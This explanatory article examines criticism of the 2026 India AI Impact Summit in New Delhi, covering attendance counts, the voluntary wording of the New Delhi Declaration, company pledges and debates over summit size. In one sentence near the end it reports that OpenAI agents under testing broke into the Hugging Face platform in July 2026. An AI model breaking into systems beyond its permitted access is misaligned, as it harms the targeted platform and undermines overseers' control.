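# Criticism of the India AI Impact Summit: outcomes and participation

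## The summit and the people who judged it

The India AI Impact Summit was an international conference and public exhibition on artificial intelligence that ran in New Delhi from 16 to 21 February 2026, a day longer than planned. India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) organised it. It was the fourth in a series of global AI summits and the first in the Global South, meaning the developing countries of Asia, Africa, Latin America and the Pacific as a political group. Heads of government, the chief executives of the largest AI companies and enormous crowds of young Indians attended.

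Criticism of the summit began before it opened and was still appearing in April. Think tanks, magazines, newspapers and rights groups complained that the closing text, the New Delhi Declaration, is non-binding. They also objected to the prominence of business deals during the week, the disorder at the venue, and the small role given to civil society, such as rights groups, unions and community associations. Some contrasted India's ambitions with its 27th place in an index that ranks how prepared a government or country is to use AI.

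### The three summits before Delhi

Britain called the first summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, to address the dangers of frontier AI, the most capable models of the day. It produced a declaration by 28 countries and the EU and an agreement that states would test new models before release, and it led governments to set up AI safety institutes. The Seoul summit of May 2024, meant to build on that work, produced plans for a network of those institutes and voluntary safety commitments from sixteen companies. Paris, in February 2025, widened the subject to sustainability, the public interest and access to computing infrastructure. Nearly sixty states endorsed its closing statement, a political act with no legal force, but the United States and Britain refused. This history comes from Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection of essays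 from the think tank Carnegie India. They counted the references to "AI safety" in each summit's text: 15 at Bletchley, 14 at Seoul, six at Paris and none at Delhi.

The AI summits already relied on promises before Delhi. The Seoul commitments were demanding on paper. Companies promised to define intolerable levels of risk and not to develop or deploy any model they could not keep below them. But several signatories have still not published the safety frameworks they promised, according to *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, an analysis by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS).

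The Delhi summit broke with the earlier format by admitting the public. The AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* describes the previous summits as typically invite-only, with the second day reserved for closed talks between governments and industry. The next summit is due in Geneva in 2027.

### How the Delhi week worked

The summit combined a trade fair, an open conference and a diplomatic meeting at the Bharat Mandapam convention complex, with some sessions in two other government buildings. Much of the argument about the summit comes from people judging different parts of it.

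The trade fair, the India AI Impact Expo, covered more than 70,000 square metres. In PMINDIA's *PM to inaugurate India AI Impact Expo 2026 on 16th February*, the Prime Minister's Office promised over 300 pavilions and demonstrations, more than 600 startups and 13 country pavilions. Prime Minister Narendra Modi was to open the expo on the evening of Monday 16 February.

The talks, panels and roundtables around it comprised more than 500 sessions with over 3,250 speakers, according to the same notice. *India's 'AI Impact Summit' Promises Little More Than Spectacle* (Gupta, 2026) uses a larger total of 793 public events. Officials had also held close to 500 pre-summit events in half a year, according to *What Is at Stake as Global Leaders Gather for India's AI Summit* (Bansal, 2026). Casebooks on AI in fields such as health, energy and farming were launched on Tuesday, and a research symposium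 took place on Wednesday.

The summit began on Monday, but its formal opening ceremony took place on the fourth day, Thursday 19 February, because the diplomatic events were held then. PMINDIA's *PM to inaugurate India AI Impact Summit 2026 on 19 February* gives the timetable. Modi, President Emmanuel Macron of France and the UN Secretary-General were to speak from about 9:40 in the morning, and the leaders would then tour the country pavilions. The Leaders' Plenary followed at noon, with heads of state, ministers and officials of international bodies setting out their priorities on AI. At 5:30 Modi was to join company executives at a CEO Roundtable on investment, research, supply chains and deployment. The organisers closed the summit to ordinary visitors that day for restricted sessions. Friday was for the council of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body, and, according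 to IndiaAI's *Agenda* page, for adopting the leaders' declaration. The text came out a day later, on 21 February.

India's foreign ministry counted 20 world leaders, 45 ministerial-level delegations and 100 countries, according to *India AI Impact Summit 2026 concludes with strong global endorsement* (2026) from the state broadcaster's News On AIR. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all attended. China sent a smaller delegation than it had to the Paris summit, and IAPS suggests the Chinese New Year holiday was one reason.

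### Sutras, chakras and what India wanted

The organisers gave the programme a Sanskrit vocabulary that turns up all through the coverage. The three themes, People, Planet and Progress, were "sutras", a word for guiding principles or threads. Under them sat seven working areas, the "chakras". The Press Information Bureau's *India-AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), the government's background paper, explains them as follows:

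- Human Capital: retraining workers for an economy with AI in it.
- Inclusion for Social Empowerment: shared AI tools that reach people whom public services often miss.
- Safe and Trusted AI: turning general principles of responsible AI into workable safety and governance frameworks.
- Resilience, Innovation and Efficiency: the environmental and resource costs of large AI systems.
- Science: using AI for discovery, and evening out access to data and computing power for research.
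- Democratizing AI Resources: affordable access to what one needs to build AI in the first place.
- AI for Economic Growth and Social Good: finding successful uses that others can copy.

Officials sometimes confused the summit's Sanskrit terms. The Expo notice, for example, calls People, Planet and Progress "chakras". Gupta reads the Sanskrit as part of the ruling party's politics of cultural majoritarianism and notes that it has no basis in existing international AI policy.

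Modi set out India's aims in his opening speech, summarised by PMINDIA (2026). He said that AI must be democratised and become a tool of inclusion, "particularly for the Global South". He wanted humans to keep command of AI, developers to share their code openly, and AI-generated content to be labelled. He grouped his principles under the acronym MANAV, whose N stands for national sovereignty. AI sovereignty, a phrase that came up all week, means a country's ability to use and control AI without depending on a foreign government or company that could withdraw it.

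A second aim, which the government stated openly, was national promotion. According to official notices, the summit "aims to position India as a leader in the field of AI", and Modi closed by inviting the world to design and develop in India. The outcomes that the Press Information Bureau listed in January were also largely domestic: practical deployment, skills, regional readiness for industrial growth, and partnerships between government, universities and firms. Critics who fault the summit for failing to produce international rules are therefore judging it by a goal that the hosts had not put first. Their criticism can still be fair, because a leaders' declaration was on the agenda and earlier summits had led people to expect one.

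### How many people came

The attendance figures range from 35,000 to 600,000, mostly because they count different things. Indian reports usually give them in lakh, a unit of 100,000.

| Date in 2026 | Figure | Who gave it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 February | 35,000 | The government | Registrations so far |
| 15 February | 250,000 | Prime Minister's Office | Visitors expected at the Expo |
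| 16 February | 250,000 | S. Krishnan, MeitY's top civil servant | Registrations |
| 17 February | 70,000 | Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and IT | People attending on one day |
| By 21 February | 500,000 | Vaishnaw | Visitors to the exhibition |
| By 2 March | 600,000 | MeitY | Attendance in person, 16 to 21 February |

The lowest figure, 35,000 registrations, was soon out of date. IANS's *'India AI Impact Summit' attracts 35,000 registrations to date* (2026) reported it as a running total two weeks before the opening, yet Bansal was still using it on the first day. That same Monday, Krishnan announced more than 250,000 registrations and said the response had exceeded expectations, as quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Over 2.5 Lakh Register for AI Impact Summit* (2026). His figure matches the previous day's forecast of Expo visitors, so the two are easily confused. Registrations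 then passed 300,000, and the government extended the event by a day, to 21 February, according to Outlook Business' *India AI Impact Summit Extended Till February 21; Here's Why* (2026). This is why some accounts end the summit on 20 February and others on the 21st.

The daily attendance figures conflict. Business Today's *'If anybody has faced any problems...'* (2026) reports Vaishnaw as saying that more than 70,000 people attended on Tuesday, while Telangana Today (2026) gives the same number for Monday. Monday is more likely, because Business Today's report is timed at 3:15 on Tuesday afternoon, too early for a full count of that day. In Mukesh's *Over 2.5 Lakh At AI Summit In Delhi On Day 2* (2026), the minister says that more than 250,000 people thronged the site in a single day. That figure contradicts the 70,000 if both refer to the same day, and it looks like the registration total.

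Vaishnaw gave the 500,000 figure at the closing press conference, and News On AIR reported it on the morning of 21 February, before the extra day's visitors could have added much. If 70,000 people came on Monday and the general public stayed out on Thursday, the other three days would have needed over 140,000 visitors each, about twice Monday's crowd. That is possible, and more plausible if the organisers counted entries rather than separate people, so that a student who came on three days counts three times. Shaastra's *Scaling the summit* (2026), in the magazine of the engineering institute IIT Madras, does call the half-million "footfalls".

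The 600,000 figure appeared in an agency story of 2 March, LatestLY's *India AI Impact Summit 2026 concludes with landmark global declarations* (2026). MeitY repeats it on its own site, in Digital India's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), and lists 900,000 online views separately. The extra day may explain the rise from 500,000. Neither account describes the counting method.

Singh and colleagues nonetheless use the figure of 600,000, as does *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026), which sets it beside about 1,000 participants at Paris and 100 at Bletchley. But the smaller numbers are for gatherings of invited delegates, and most of the 600,000 must have been visits to a public exhibition. The fair comparison for Bletchley's 100 would be the guests at Delhi's leaders' day. Delhi was certainly the largest of the four summits, but the headline number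 doesn't show how much larger it was as a diplomatic meeting.

### Who passed judgement, and when

Several of the best-known verdicts on the summit came out before anyone knew how it would end. In order of date, the main critics were:

- 15 February: Apar Gupta, a lawyer and the founding director of the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, wrote in the online magazine Tech Policy Press that the summit was best understood as spectacle.
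- 18 February: Sinha (2026), in *India's AI Summit Could Prove to be New Delhi's Lost Opportunity*, also in Tech Policy Press, called the Paris and Delhi summits trade events in search of private investment.
- 18 February: the London think tank behind Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) expected little progress on international governance from so crowded a platform.
- 20 February: the rights group Amnesty International, in Amnesty International's *India's AI Impact Summit Fails to Rein in Destructive Practices of Governments* (2026), contrasted the summit's rhetoric with harmful uses of AI in India.
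- 3 March: Latha Jishnu attacked the plan to make India a hub for data centres in Down To Earth's *India's challenging AI predicament*, a column for an Indian environmental magazine.
- 2 April: Sacha Alanoca and Chinasa Okolo, writing for the Brookings Institution in Washington, argued that companies had captured the agenda.
- Early April: Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, again in Tech Policy Press, found that the summits had taken up the language of multistakeholder governance, in which governments, companies, researchers and civil society all take part, with limited participation to match.

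Some assessments were more favourable. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (12 March 2026) saw the American endorsement of the declaration as a sign that Washington may support voluntary cooperation. On 30 April, Singh and colleagues credited India with showing that a developing country can set the terms of a global conversation on technology.

The three pieces from 15 and 18 February are partly forecasts and came out before the summit's outcomes were known, so they are not findings about what it achieved. Chatham House predicted that the summit would "likely fall short of producing any meaningful international governance agreement". Sinha doubted that a declaration would lead to real leadership on governance, but thought that India's request for companies to share data on how people use AI could prove valuable if it succeeded. Thirteen AI developers later signed voluntary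 commitments that include publishing such data, which gave India at least a promise of what it had requested.

Other parts of the early pieces were not predictions. Gupta's tally of who organised the sessions describes a programme that already existed on 15 February, so its accuracy depends on the counting. Three days later, Sinha relied on the Internet Freedom Foundation's analysis of the programme, and in April Alanoca and Okolo cited Sinha's article for it. All three sources therefore rely on one analysis by one advocacy group for this point.

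## The New Delhi Declaration and its voluntary wording

The New Delhi Declaration runs to fewer than a thousand words, and much of it describes other documents. It has a preamble and seven headings, one for each chakra. Under each heading the signatories make a general statement about AI and then mention a platform, charter or handbook from the summit's working groups. Critics object that the declaration does not oblige anyone to do anything, and they are right about the wording. It is less clear whether the same governments would have signed a stronger text.

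### The text, pillar by pillar

India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published the declaration with its list of endorsers. The table shows what the declaration covers and the verbs it uses for each subject, since the verbs matter more in judging how much the endorsers committed to.

| Pillar | What it names | What the signatories do | Status in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratizing AI Resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | Take note | Voluntary and non-binding |
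| Economic Growth and Social Good | Global AI Impact Commons | Take note | Voluntary |
| Secure and Trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons, with a guidance note | Recognize its development | Voluntary and non-binding |
| Science | International Network of AI for Science Institutions | Take note | Voluntary and collaborative |
| Access for Social Empowerment | An unnamed platform for exchanging knowledge | Take note of its development | Voluntary and collaborative |
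| Human Capital | Reskilling principles and a workforce playbook | Take note | Voluntary (the principles) |
| Resilience, Innovation, and Efficiency | Guiding principles and an infrastructure playbook | Recognize that the principles "would guide us"; take note of the playbook | Voluntary (the principles); a "reference resource" (the playbook) |

"Take note" is a diplomatic term that, in UN resolutions, signals neither approval nor disapproval. So the governments on the list acknowledged the existence of the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, a framework for widening access to the resources that AI development needs, but did not adopt it. A government that wanted to go further had to endorse the Charter separately. Singh and colleagues count 25 countries and international organisations that did, compared with 92 for the declaration.

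The New Delhi Declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times, "take note" six times and "non-binding" three times. It does not contain "safety", "human rights", "risk", "privacy", "climate" or "inclusion", or the word "shall", which treaty drafters use to create a duty. "Committed" appears only in the last sentence, where the signatories "remain committed to advancing our shared aspirations".

Some of these words appeared in the summit's own terminology but were dropped from the declaration. The chakra called "Safe and Trusted AI" became "Secure and Trusted AI", and "Inclusion for Social Empowerment" became "Access for Social Empowerment". According to Singh and colleagues, the working group on trust had proposed an "AI Safety Commons", a shared store of tools for testing AI systems in the Global South. The declaration instead includes a Trusted AI Commons with much the same purpose.

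Press reports credited the declaration with more than it contains. Nolan's (2026) Fortune report, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, lists ethical safeguards and transparency among its ambitions. An AFP story published in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn on 22 February describes a cautious tone on dangers ranging from misinformation and surveillance to new pathogens. The declaration mentions none of these. It addresses danger only in half a sentence on the importance of understanding "potential security aspects", followed by support for security, industry's voluntary measures, technical solutions and policies "that enable innovation".

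The substance of the declaration was settled before the summit began, and the discussions in Delhi did not change it. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a restricted paper dated 10 February, contains a revised draft that differs from the published version only in spelling, grammar, punctuation and a blank for the number of countries. Nolan reports that people expected the declaration on Friday but got it late on Saturday. Since the text was already settled, the extra day was most likely spent gathering countries' endorsements.

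### What a binding clause would need

A text binds a state under international law when the state has agreed to be bound, usually by ratifying a treaty. The clause must also impose a duty on someone. The law does not strictly require a deadline or a body to monitor compliance, but without them it is very hard to show that a government has failed to meet its commitment.

The declaration's sentence on energy has none of these. In it the signatories "underscore the importance of developing energy efficient AI systems". No conduct could breach that. A government could approve a hundred wasteful data centres and go on underscoring the importance of efficient ones. An invented binding version might read:

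> Each party shall require the operator of any data centre above 50 megawatts on its territory to publish the site's electricity and water use by 31 March each year, beginning in 2028. A committee of independent experts shall report annually on which parties have complied.

This clause would require each government to make operators publish by a set date, and a committee would notice if a government did nothing. The clause is also quite mild, since it would not stop anyone from building a data centre or even require an efficient one. In *India's AI summit contradictions could undermine its credibility*, Mishra (2026) made the same complaint about the Declaration's actual text in May, saying that it has no enforcement mechanism and refers to many stakeholders without a clear order of responsibility among them.

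The New Delhi Declaration lacks deliverables with deadlines as well as legal force, so nobody will be able to report that its signatories delivered late. A voluntary promise can still be specific. In the 2024 Seoul commitments, companies undertook to publish a safety framework "by the upcoming AI Summit in France", according to the text reproduced in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. No court could enforce that promise, but because it specified a deliverable and a deadline, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy could later report that several signatories had not delivered.

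Governments do accept binding digital rules in other settings. In *What the India AI Summit Leader's Declaration Means for the Future*, Chandrasekhar and Ávila (2026) point to recent trade agreements between the United States and India, the United States and Indonesia, and the EU and the South American bloc Mercosur, which they say require the parties to adapt their laws so that data can flow freely and to protect intellectual property and trade secrets more strictly. The declaration, by contrast, mentions open-source AI favorably, "where appropriate", but makes no concrete commitment. The comparison is a little unfair, because each side in a trade deal makes concessions in return for others, and a text for ninety governments involves no such bargain. It still shows that the weak wording was a choice about this subject and this forum, since India and the United States were able to bind themselves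 on digital policy elsewhere.

### Who endorsed it

Accounts of the number of endorsers differ because more joined after the summit. During the summit week, IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw expected at least 70 signatories, according to TIME. The declaration had 88 when it was published on Saturday 21 February, and Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026) counts 86 countries and two international organisations. Three days later, the IT ministry added Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). One more endorser has since been added, and the foreign ministry's list now has 92 entries, made up of 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), a UN agency that finances farming in poor rural areas.

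Several published figures are therefore out of date rather than wrong. Mishra was still using 88 in May. But Singh and colleagues count the EU and IFAD twice in one place, where they give 92 countries plus those two organisations.

All 27 EU members endorsed the declaration, but only 12 of Africa's 54 states did. Nigeria, South Africa, Argentina, Pakistan, Turkey and Vietnam are not on the list of endorsers, and neither is the African Union Commission, which had endorsed the Paris statement a year earlier. These absences are conspicuous because India presented the summit as the Global South's own. They do not show that these governments refused to endorse the declaration. Even Bangladesh, India's neighbour, joined three days late, so some of the others may never have got round to it.

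The declaration still drew a broad range of signatories. Sharma (2026) points out in *The India AI Impact Summit, Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary for the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, that Israel and Iran both signed, as did Russia and Ukraine.

### What the critics wanted instead

Amba Kak, co-director of the AI Now Institute, gave the quickest verdict, calling the declaration "another round of generic voluntary promises" in the AFP story. "Generic" is fair, because without the Sanskrit and the titles of the attached documents, the text could have come from almost any international meeting on technology in the past decade.

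Amnesty International's demand was more specific. Erika Guevara Rosas, its senior director for research and campaigns, called on states to adopt binding rules with "clear prohibitions around technologies that are incompatible with human rights". Her criticism was aimed at India as well as the industry. Amnesty investigated facial recognition in Hyderabad in 2021, and in 2024 it documented an automated system in the state of Telangana that shut thousands of people out of help with food, income and housing. Making the declaration binding would not be enough to meet her demand, since a treaty that only required states to share data sets would not prohibit any technology. In the pillar on social empowerment, the signatories praise AI for "enabling individuals to access" services, but according to Amnesty's evidence, automation did the reverse in Telangana. The declaration includes nothing on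 what a government owes to people whom such a system wrongly turns away.

A month later, Derechos Digitales, a Latin American digital rights group that had sent people to Delhi, made two further objections in *AI Impact Summit* (2026). The first was that the declaration treats AI as inevitable. The paper quotes the preamble, which says today's choices "will shape the AI-enabled world that future generations will inherit", and finds little room there for anyone to decide what role AI should have. The rest of the declaration supports this reading. Every pillar aims for more AI, and no sentence allows that a country might sensibly keep AI out of some part of public life.

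The second objection was that praise for energy-efficient AI "completely erases" concern about the social and environmental effects of data centres. That is slightly overstated, since the resilience pillar opens by recognising AI's growing demands "on energy, infrastructure, and natural resources". But the drafters never mention data centres, or the water and land of the people who live beside them, and efficiency does little to address those people's concerns if the number of sites keeps growing. The omission was convenient for India, which was then collecting promises of very large data centres.

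Derechos Digitales also welcomed the declaration's respect for national sovereignty, which leaves governments free to legislate at home, and its reference to existing international initiatives, which the group took as support for the UN's work on AI. That reading is generous, as the declaration does not name the UN.

Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with extreme risks from AI, told Nolan that people in the corridors had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control "with greater urgency than ever", but that none of it reached the official outcome. Those discussions could not have changed the wording, which was fixed before most of those people arrived. IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes* page lists papers on "AI and Child Safety" and "AI and Climate" alongside the declaration, but the endorsers did not even take note of either paper.

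### Why the United States signed this time

The main defence of the declaration is the number and range of its signatories. Vaishnaw told reporters that the aim of spreading AI resources to everyone in society "has been accepted by all", according to The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Sharma is more candid about the trade-off, saying that including many parties usually means "incessant dilution of language" and that the pillars were therefore bound to be broad. In return, India got a single text backed by both the United States and China. Singh and colleagues take this as proof that India balanced very different approaches to AI.

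The trade-off was probably real, but the usual account of it is slightly wrong. China needed little persuading, since it had already endorsed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration and the Paris statement. The United States and Britain had refused to sign in Paris, but that statement was also non-binding, so weak legal force cannot explain why they signed the Delhi declaration.

The vocabulary had changed since Paris, however. The Paris text was titled "Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet" and still referred to AI safety. The Delhi text does not use the words "inclusive", "sustainable" or "safety". It instead refers to respect for national sovereignty and favourably mentions industry's own voluntary measures. Some of the missing words appear in side documents that the United States could ignore, such as the paper on climate and an "Alliance for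 Advancing Inclusion Through AI". It looks very much as if somebody removed the words most likely to annoy Washington, though no public record shows who asked for what in the drafting.

Britain's signature is harder to explain, because the Delhi text is vaguer on both issues Britain cited when it refused to sign in Paris. Singh and colleagues quote Britain as saying that the Paris statement lacked clarity on global governance and did too little about national security.

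The day before the declaration came out, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and led the US delegation, told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He dismissed "ideological, risk-focused obsessions, such as climate or equity", and neither "climate" nor "equity" appears in the declaration, which his government endorsed. He complained that the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance keeps up an atmosphere of fear. He also told other governments that they could serve their people without joining international schemes that were "purely symbolic" or that took away their self-determination.

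The declaration plainly sacrifices no self-determination. By Kratsios's own distinction, it therefore risks being one of the purely symbolic efforts he warned against, yet the United States joined it.

Kratsios called policy frameworks that protect the public "necessary" for trust, and said the administration wanted national legislation to protect children, intellectual property and workers. He argued that governance "must be local". Most of the speech was a sales pitch. He defined AI sovereignty as owning and using the best available technology, which he presented as American, without waiting to build everything at home. He announced a scheme to include partner countries' leading firms in American export packages, new lending programmes to help poorer countries pay for them, and a technology corps within the Peace Corps to help with installation. Dawn reports that on the same day the United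 States and India signed a separate declaration favouring an approach "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation".

Kak argues that the United States signing in Delhi, after refusing to in Paris, shows that the agenda is "AI-industry approved" and does not meaningfully protect the public. Brookings' March 2026 analysis, *Sovereignty, safety, and scale*, is more hopeful about voluntary cooperation and finds the signature notable because the Trump administration has withdrawn from several multilateral bodies.

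These readings are compatible, since a text can please the industry and also be the most that Washington would agree to. The wording supports Kak's reading better, although there is no evidence that companies helped draft it. Brookings offers a tentative prediction, which later events have done little to support. By July, Brookings itself had published a briefing paper titled *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). The White House did reach an agreement on advanced AI in late September, but it was with the companies. According to Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks* (2026), the firms are to set up their own safety controls and submit them to internal and independent external review. This is also self-policing, but it includes an outside check, which the New Delhi Declaration did not call for.

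### What the companies promised

The summit's other text, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, came from a group of AI developers, who announced it on 19 February. Singh and colleagues count thirteen signatories, including Amazon, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Indian developer Sarvam AI. *The Big Picture*, by the Washington consultancy The Asia Group, adds Microsoft, Google, the Canadian firm Cohere and three more Indian signatories, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket.

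Under the first of the two commitments, companies will study how people use their systems and publish the results in anonymised, aggregated form, so that governments can see how AI affects jobs, skills and productivity. Only the companies have this valuable information. The IT ministry describes the commitment more loosely in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026), saying that participants will "generate evidence that supports policymaking", which a company can do while showing the public very little of that evidence.

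The second commitment, on testing, is to help build data sets and benchmarks for under-represented languages and cultures. AI models tend to work best in English and a few other well-documented languages, and a model that gives sound medical advice in English may give poor advice in Santali without anyone at the company noticing. The ministry's description leaves signatories "flexibility" over tools and methods. That is sensible, since languages differ, but two companies could both keep the promise and produce results that nobody can compare.

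Neither commitment deals with dangerous capabilities, the sole subject of the Seoul commitments. DGA Group, another consultancy, observes in *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) that Indian officials were trying to broaden what AI governance covers, and that safety was not a core theme. Chandrasekhar and Ávila say more bluntly that the goal is to deploy AI everywhere with little regard for harm to people or the environment.

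Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for AI safety, was milder than either. He told Nolan it was "a good sign" that there were any commitments at all, and he hoped they would start a process leading to binding international agreements. Nolan presents this as a comment on the company pledges, but in the AFP story Russell says nearly the same thing about Saturday's declaration, which he called "not completely inconsequential".

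### What had come of it by December 2026

The Global AI Impact Commons, a working website that Singh and colleagues describe in an essay, has produced the most tangible results. Each entry describes an AI system already in use, in a standard format that covers its results, its partners, and the money, staff and technology it needed. A health official, for example, can use an entry to judge whether another country's tool would work at home. One entry covers Adalat AI, a system for Indian courtrooms. It needs modest resources and relies on a common-law tradition that India shares with several African countries, where pilots are under way.

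The essay supports the project but raises concerns about its future. Checking new submissions and updating old entries takes a permanent institution and steady money, and the declaration provides neither. Singh and colleagues' best suggestion is that the Commons should also include systems that missed their aims, harmed users or shut down. Officials deciding what to buy need to know how often such projects work, and they can't learn that from success stories alone. Chandrasekhar and Ávila worry instead about control. They think a store of free material becomes a commons only when the communities behind it have a say in how it develops and get something back.

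The visible output of the other instruments is mostly documents. The IndiaAI page offers the Charter, a framework for the Trusted AI Commons, the reskilling principles, the resilience principles and a document on the science network. Some of these may be useful, but the framework for the Commons is still some way short of the platform it describes.

The company commitments are harder to assess because they have no deadline. As of early December, none of the thirteen companies appears to have published usage data or a language benchmark expressly to fulfil the Delhi pledge. Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026) describes the closest equivalent, a partnership from September. Its 60 founding signatories, including frontier AI labs and governments, aim to let more than three billion people use AI in their own language and voice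 within five years. This goal is similar to the second commitment but adds a numerical target and a deadline. It is not clear whether the commitment led to the partnership.

An Indian minister has since described the summit in stronger terms than its declaration supports. On 7 July Kirti Vardhan Singh, a junior foreign minister, addressed the UN dialogue that Kratsios had criticised. According to IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026), he said that AI governance must preserve human oversight, uphold human rights and prevent misuse, and that the Delhi summit had reflected these principles. Modi's opening speech did call for humans to keep command of AI, but the declaration contains none of the three principles.

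## Whether so large a summit can advance AI governance

The declaration may be weak because it was poorly drafted or because the meeting could never have agreed on anything stronger. Chatham House predicted the second problem on 18 February, three days before the declaration came out, but still expected useful conversations in Delhi, where some of its own staff were taking part.

### The case for smaller meetings

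Chatham House thought the Delhi summit was too crowded a platform to tangibly advance AI governance. The summit series has grown since 2023 to include more countries, companies and organisations, and the Delhi organisers set seven discussion themes, which they called chakras. Safety and security had once defined the agenda, but in Delhi they competed for attention with promises to make AI more powerful and spread it faster.

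An agreement would also have to include the United States and China to cover the most powerful AI systems. But American and Chinese companies are racing each other, and neither government wants to give up an advantage. Chatham House called a global treaty "a distant dream".

Its answer, which it called "splintering to scale", was for experts or neighbouring countries to work out solutions in small meetings, test them, and bring them to a large summit once they had support. States with a name for building consensus, such as Singapore, Brazil and Switzerland, could champion the results. It gave several examples of such work:

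- The International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on AI risks by scientists from many countries. Chatham House believes that bodies led by scientists can take some of the politics out of the subject, so that rival countries trust the findings.
- The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which had not yet reported and which Chatham House hoped would have the same effect.
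- The annual conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), due the following week. Scientists from many countries, including China, would discuss research and regulation there with no host nation's prestige at stake.
- Talks among scientists and experts, convened by civil society groups, on "red lines", meaning AI risks that nobody should accept, such as help with bioterrorism.

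These examples show how to produce evidence and proposals better than they show how to get governments to accept them. Chatham House itself mentions that the United States did not back the Safety Report, so the project had already lost one of the two governments whose agreement matters most. A small meeting makes it easier to write a good rule, but Washington and Beijing still have to accept that rule when somebody tries to apply it more widely.

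Chatham House also warned that small groups can repeat the inequalities of power that obstruct AI governance elsewhere. The Seoul summit is an example. Singh and colleagues list its declaration's endorsers as Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Britain, the United States and the EU. This was the smallest group of endorsers in the series, and it backed a network of safety institutes, a more practical result than most summits produce. But all ten countries are rich, and the group did not include India, Brazil, South Africa or China.

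### How the forecast held up

Chatham House was right that the Delhi summit would produce no meaningful agreement on governance, but this was a fairly safe prediction. In DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026), Konstantinos Komaitis points out that the earlier summits were not set up to produce binding standards either. They aimed at practical results, such as the safety institute Britain announced at Bletchley.

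Delhi did not do well at building coalitions. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* compares it with the Paris summit, where 91 partners, including 11 governments, formed a coalition on the environmental costs of AI. Delhi produced a working website, the Global AI Impact Commons, but no new coalition of middle powers, the countries that have some influence in world affairs but cannot match the United States or China.

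It is harder to show that crowding caused the result. Visitors to the expo had no say in the declaration, whose substance officials had already settled. The number of governments could matter more, because each one can object to a phrase. But almost three times as many countries backed Bletchley's declaration as Seoul's, and the two used the term "AI safety" about equally often. The term disappeared only in the Delhi declaration, and US objections probably explain that better than the number of governments.

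Small meetings since February have a mixed record. In June the leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, met at Évian in France. According to Brookings, they made fairly specific commitments on protecting children, such as chatbots that adapt their language to a child's age and coordinated measures against AI-generated abuse material. This supports Chatham House's view, because a small group with a narrow subject got further than ninety governments did at the India summit with seven broad subjects. But the leaders' texts left out the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, which includes a framework for companies to report on how they manage AI risks.

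Other groups formed around the United States and China. In June, the United States convened its partners in Washington under Pax Silica, an initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, and signed a joint statement in favour of growth with 34 other countries. In July, 29 countries, none of them Western and few of them African, signed an agreement to set up China's World AI Cooperation Organization. Several people at a Brookings dialogue that month saw a risk that the two initiatives would deepen the split. Separate groups like these are unlikely to grow into a global arrangement.

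Chatham House's next major paper on the subject, *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, March 2026), was more pessimistic about meetings of any size. It argued that better-designed summits could not fix the problem. The United States has no incentive to restrain its companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home. China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Many developing countries care more about getting AI infrastructure than about writing their own rules for it.

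Wilkinson and colleagues think a crisis is more likely to change these positions. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 led to international nuclear safety norms, and the financial crash of 2007–08 led to the Financial Stability Board. They admit that crises don't reliably produce good rules, so they want governments to draft treaties and agree on red lines in advance. This is a better argument for small meetings than the one in February, because it explains why governments that refuse a proposal today might accept it later.

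The February comment had also warned that a crisis might come before effective rules. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were being tested broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The break-in made one participant in the Brookings dialogue more alarmed about the risks of frontier AI.

### From safety to impact

Sinha instead attributed the disappointment to the hosts having wanted something else. After the Paris summit, Sinha had written that its structure, focus and even its name marked a deliberate move from safety and regulation to innovation and use. In Delhi, this shift reached its "logical conclusion". Sinha saw the same search for private investment as in Paris, although the Sanskrit phrases and talk of democratising AI made the summit look new. India's own AI guidelines, released in the run-up, regulated AI about as lightly as possible.

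When the summit series began, some people hoped it would become something like the UN climate conferences, with governments adding to their commitments each time. Sinha, who did not propose a smaller meeting, thought India could have taken a first step by bringing middle powers together to pool resources and use their shared markets as leverage.

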